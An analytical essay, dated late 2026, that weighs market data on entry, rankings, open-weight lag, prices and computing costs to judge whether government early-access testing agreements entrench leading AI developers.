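If early access were entrenching the leading AI developers, fewer companies would reach the frontier, the same ones would stay on top, everyone else would fall further behind, and customers would pay more. Market data from 2023 to late 2026 mostly show the opposite. New companies entered, the leaders changed places and prices fell. The exception is at the top, where three American companies made the six highest-ranked models in October 2026. The cost of computing power explains this concentration better than government testing does.

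Even a clear match with all four signs would not prove entrenchment. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market can become more concentrated because efficient firms win customers. The answer also depends on how the market is defined. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%, according to figures in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). A common index of concentration sums the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. These three companies alone contribute 2,470. But Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one supplier raises the figure to 4,810.

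### Who arrived and who stayed on top

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead over every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' votes. The top four were so close that Korinek and Vipra expected users to prefer the first to the fourth only 57.7% of the time.

However, reaching last year's standard is much easier than reaching this year's. On 27 October 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57. These two companies made all of the top five models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50. A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index, though it was initially available only to selected users.

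The rankings of 2024 and 2026 measure different things, so only large changes between them mean much:

| Developer | US testing agreement | November 2024 | 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024 | First | Second |
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Fourth | First |
| Google | May 2026 | Second | Third |
| xAI | May 2026 | Third | No model in the top six |
| Meta | Not among the five in May 2026 | In the top ten | No model in the top six |
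| Moonshot | Not among the five in May 2026 | Outside the top four | Best open-weight model |

This is weak evidence for the critics, even though the two companies with the oldest agreements came out on top. If officials had picked two of the top four companies of 2024 at random, and the agreements had no effect, those two would still have had a one in six chance of finishing first and second. Officials actually chose companies that already looked promising, which made that result more likely. Google then took first place after less than six months with an American agreement.

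xAI is the best example of entry without early access. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and its Grok-2 was among the top three models 17 months later, long before the company had an American testing agreement. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. By October 2026 xAI had an agreement but no model in the top six, so the agreement evidently didn't keep it there.

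Early contact with officials did not help Inflection AI pay for computing. It was on the White House's list in 2023, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.AI that year. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of the best models played an important part in all three cases.

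Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere have survived by competing on price or speed rather than capability. In a July 2026 snapshot, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed models from both companies among the cheapest and one of Cohere's among the quickest to respond, but none from either company among the most capable. Neither company was among the five developers with American agreements in May. The lack of an agreement could be a reason they are not at the frontier, or it could be a result, since officials have little reason to examine a cheap, fast model for dangerous new abilities.

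Anthropic's growth is also evidence against permanent market leaders. The company was too small to have its own entry in the 2023 spending figures. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That quarter's revenue was more than five times an estimate of the whole generative AI market in 2023. Anthropic had early access for most of that time, so its rise shows that the ranking of developers could change, but not that a company without access could have changed it.

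### How far behind the others are

The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the October version of its index. About 60% of the new index relies on questions or answers that developers can't see, which makes it harder to train a model for the test. Open-weight developers may have tuned their models to the older public questions, or the new tasks may suit the leaders' models better. In either case, the jump isn't evidence of a sudden loss of competition.

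Measuring the gap in days avoids part of this problem. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model reaches a score to when an open-weight model matches it. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), published in June, predicted that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier would reach zero on that date. It extended a trend line based on the Artificial Analysis index, which showed open-weight models catching up steadily since the summer of 2024. Dborin himself doubted the prediction. When he repeated the exercise for 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap had stayed at just under five months throughout. Much of the apparent catching up had come from coding.

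A steady gap of three to five months means that followers can keep up with the frontier but not overtake it. If early access were widening the leaders' technical advantage, the gap should have grown after August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed their American agreements, but Dborin's average shows no such growth. This is decent evidence against a large effect on that advantage, though it doesn't rule out a small one or an effect on sales.

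The gap is wider for American open-weight developers, if Amazon's Ergo is typical. Amazon has money, chips and access to the White House, so exclusion by regulators is unlikely to explain its lag.

### Prices and profits

OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92% in the 20 months after it released GPT-4, while improving its models. Korinek and Vipra reported that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Economists expect prices this close to cost when several companies sell nearly the same product and each can win customers by charging slightly less.

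Price competition still limited what Anthropic could charge in 2026. The company told investors that lower prices on new models and contract discounts had reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because it had to rent expensive computing power at short notice.

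Falling prices are weaker evidence against entrenchment than they seem, because the cost of running a model of a given quality also falls. An entrenched company could halve its prices and still increase its profit margin if its costs fell by two thirds. Margins are a better guide, but a fast-growing company spends heavily on future products, which makes its current margin look low. The price data therefore count against entrenchment today, but they don't show what the leaders will charge once they stop expanding.

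### The price of computing power

A frontier model costs a lot to train but relatively little to run for each additional customer, so a developer with many customers can spread the training cost over all of them. Korinek and Vipra see this as a force towards natural monopoly, a market that can support only one company.

Simple division shows how it works. Let M be the yearly profit the whole market could yield before training costs, and F the yearly cost of staying at the frontier. If developers divide the market equally, it can support at most

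n = M / F

developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that M is $60 billion and F is $10 billion, so there is room for six. If training costs triple the next year while the market doubles, M is $120 billion and F is $30 billion, and two of the six have to leave. No regulator has done anything to them.

Korinek and Vipra did not know whether costs or the market would grow faster. They cited an estimate that spending on computing for the leading models had roughly tripled each year. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. Its latest quarterly growth was 47%, which would multiply revenue almost fivefold if it continued for a year. The market may therefore have recently grown fast enough to support more developers, but Anthropic is one successful company, and its revenue growth doesn't show whether it is profitable or how fast the whole market grew.

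Training a frontier model is still very expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. If the cost of the largest training runs has since grown two- to threefold each year, they cost roughly $1 billion to $3.5 billion in 2026. This extrapolation leaves out failed experiments and salaries.

Anthropic's securities filing gives firmer numbers. The company had committed itself to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks down the total:

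- $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026.
- About $447.5 billion falls in the period to the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.
- About $213.8 billion belongs to arrangements that Anthropic can end, or that depend on conditions not yet met.
- Another $150–175 billion in likely payments is not in the total because those contracts don't fix an amount.

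Long contracts also make computing cheaper. Anthropic reported that computing capacity rented at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. A start-up without the credit to sign such a deal therefore pays more for the same chips. The contracts also put Anthropic at risk, because some require payment even when it doesn't use the capacity. If demand fell sharply, a newcomer could rent chips cheaply while Anthropic was still paying the old price.

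Raising the money is the next obstacle. Anthropic had raised $141 billion when it filed to go public and still held $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It then offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the midpoint (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and eventually sold more than that.

Even a leading developer like Anthropic has to buy computing power from its competitors. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* lists Anthropic's commitments by supplier, including more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years and up to $45 billion to SpaceX, which owns xAI, by May 2029. Google is another supplier, and all three companies develop their own models. They evidently prefer Anthropic's money to the chance to deny a rival chips, but a small developer with a small order has less to offer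 them.

Leading developers have two further advantages that don't depend on officials. Skilled researchers want to work where the computing power is, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. A developer can also use its best model to help build the next one, which could make a lead grow by itself. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds at this.

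### What testing costs by comparison

There doesn't seem to be a reliable public figure for what a developer spends on government testing, but the government's own spending gives a rough idea of scale. If the American testing centre had its present annual budget of $10 million throughout the 20 months after the first agreements, its 40 or so evaluations cost about $400,000 each, excluding the time of experts from other agencies.

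A developer has to prepare models, answer questions, fix problems and write reports. The earlier worked example assumed this work costs $10 million a year, which would pay for 30 specialists at $300,000 each and $1 million of computing. Anthropic's promises to the government after the Fable dispute could cost much more, so the table also shows a cost of $100 million.

| Developer | Computing bill | $10 million for testing | $100 million for testing |
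|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, payments due within a year | $69.8 billion | 0.014% of the bill | 0.14% |
| A challenger near the frontier (invented) | $2 billion | 0.5% | 5% |
| A developer training one model at California's threshold | $139 million | 7.2% | 72% |

Assuming the smaller testing bill, Anthropic spends about $7,000 on computing for each dollar of testing, and the smallest developer spends $14. Anthropic's figure is too high for a strict comparison because it includes computing used to serve customers. If only a tenth of that spending went to developing new models, Anthropic would still spend about $700 for each dollar of testing.

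Testing at $10 million a year doesn't stop most companies from reaching the frontier. A challenger that can raise $2 billion for computing can raise another $10 million, and free testing would do little for one that can't. The economist who told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers hardly matter in such an expensive industry was right about the direct cost.

The last column shows where that argument fails. If offers like Anthropic's became the norm, a small developer might have to spend almost as much on testing its model as on training it.

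### Delay costs more than the tests

Waiting can cost far more than the test itself. Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a tenth of that depended on its newest model, a 30-day delay would cost it around $550 million, or 55 times the smaller testing bill.

Open-weight models make a month's delay matter more than it used to. If an open-weight model matches the frontier after 93 days, a leader that waits 30 days for clearance loses almost a third of the time in which its model is better than any free one. A closed developer whose new model is as good as the frontier was 60 days earlier has about 33 days before an open-weight model catches up, and a 30-day review would leave it about three days.

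Both companies wait equally long in this example, so the result doesn't depend on favouritism. But if the leader got clearance in 10 days because the testers knew its systems, it would keep most of its longer opportunity, while the smaller competitor would lose most of its shorter one. Customers don't all switch on the day a free model catches up, so the real losses would be smaller. Still, early access seems more likely to hurt a challenger through a difference in waiting time than through the cost of the tests. While the review stays voluntary and leaves out open-weight models, the danger is greatest for closed-model developers who feel they have to take part because they want government customers.

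### Do buyers ask for government testing?

Lost sales would matter more than either cost if customers treated a government test as a seal of approval. The law firms' warning about federal contracts is still a forecast, and no procurement rule or large buyer is publicly known to require such a test yet.

Existing purchasing rules concern a model's country of origin. Some government departments have banned Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, while private American companies may use them, according to CNBC reporting quoted by Slashdot. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees published a report recommending broader restrictions. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that its 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The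 chairs also want a standard for where models come from and a list of the AI components in a product. A supplier could meet such rules without showing its model to a government tester, but the rules would get buyers used to asking for official paperwork.

The same report has good evidence that large private buyers will use models whose makers have no standing agreement with American testers. Airbnb uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen model in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Another Qwen model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls each day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Companies like these chose the models for their price, flexibility and performance. Banks and hospitals may be more cautious, and investigators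 picked only three companies as examples, so we can't tell how common the practice is.

Government testing does not imply approval, and the results can be unflattering. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted that NIST had identified a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber operations. Officials can download and test such a model without any agreement. A result like that may attract some engineers and alarm other buyers.

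### Free foreign models and American newcomers

Chinese open-weight models put pressure on the leaders, but this hardly appears in spending data. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing because they run the models on their own or rented computers. A market share based on payments to developers would therefore count this use as zero.

Measures of use, by contrast, suggest that customers have alternatives to OpenAI and Anthropic. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was then processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. This comparison is weak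 evidence of which company is bigger, because the dates are almost five months apart and a token from a small model is worth less than one from a large model.

Customers can have a free alternative to the leaders' models even while it gets harder to start an American competitor. Suppose a leader's model does $10 worth of work for a customer, a newcomer's does $7, and a free Chinese model does $6, with equal running costs. The customer will pay at most $4 more for the leader's model than for the free one, and at most $1 more for the newcomer's. The free model limits what the leader can charge but takes away nearly all of the newcomer's income. The newcomer still has to pay for training, and investors may reasonably decide that $1 isn't enough to cover that.

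Competition from abroad can therefore protect customers while discouraging domestic entry. The House report found that no American open-weight developer offers a competitive alternative at the price and performance customers want. It attributes the Chinese developers' low prices partly to state investment funds and subsidised computing, and their models' quality partly to distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model). The chairs wrote the report to argue for limits on Chinese models, and their account of the Chinese government's motives is less certain than what Airbnb and DoorDash told them about their own systems. But if the chairs are right about distillation, developers can follow the frontier cheaply by training on the outputs of models that others paid to develop.

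This competition may not last. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company can keep using weights it has already downloaded but would miss later versions. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months.

### What limits on open models would change

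US officials began considering restrictions in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions for such conduct.

On 24 July a group of technology companies answered with a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open models create competition among developers, chipmakers and cloud services, and that customers who can run a model themselves aren't locked into one supplier. They admitted that nobody can recall a model's weights after release. Many of the signatories sell chips or services used with open models, so they have a commercial reason to want more open models.

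Fox Business noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were not among the first signatories. By the following Monday, 76 companies supported the letter, and Cybersecurity Dive named Google and OpenAI among them. Companies trying to use regulation to remove their cheapest competitors would have had reason not to sign. But signing a letter is easy, so it is weak evidence of their motives.

The effect of any limit depends on which models it covers. A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure would leave most private companies free to use them. It would protect both American open-weight developers and the leaders from Chinese competition for the customers it covered. In the invented example, removing the free model lets the newcomer charge more than $1 and the leader more than $4. Competition between the two would limit both prices, but the newcomer's prospects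 would improve because customers paid more. Whether anyone entered would still depend on computing costs, so the report's call for a national effort to build American open models matters as much as the ban.

A limit on every capable open-weight model would remove the American newcomers along with the Chinese ones and leave customers with the closed models of a few companies, most of which already have testing agreements. A government might have good safety reasons for such a limit. The House report cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The report also says that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that making AI markets more competitive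 could conflict with making AI safe.

If officials instead ended the exemption and required open-weight models to pass the same review as closed ones, early access would become much more valuable. Releasing weights can't be undone, so testers would probably want to be surer before they let an unfamiliar developer release them, much as Carpenter's drug regulator waits longer when it knows less about a company. A developer with no agreement would then need one to release its model at all, and the free alternatives that now keep prices down would also have to wait for review.
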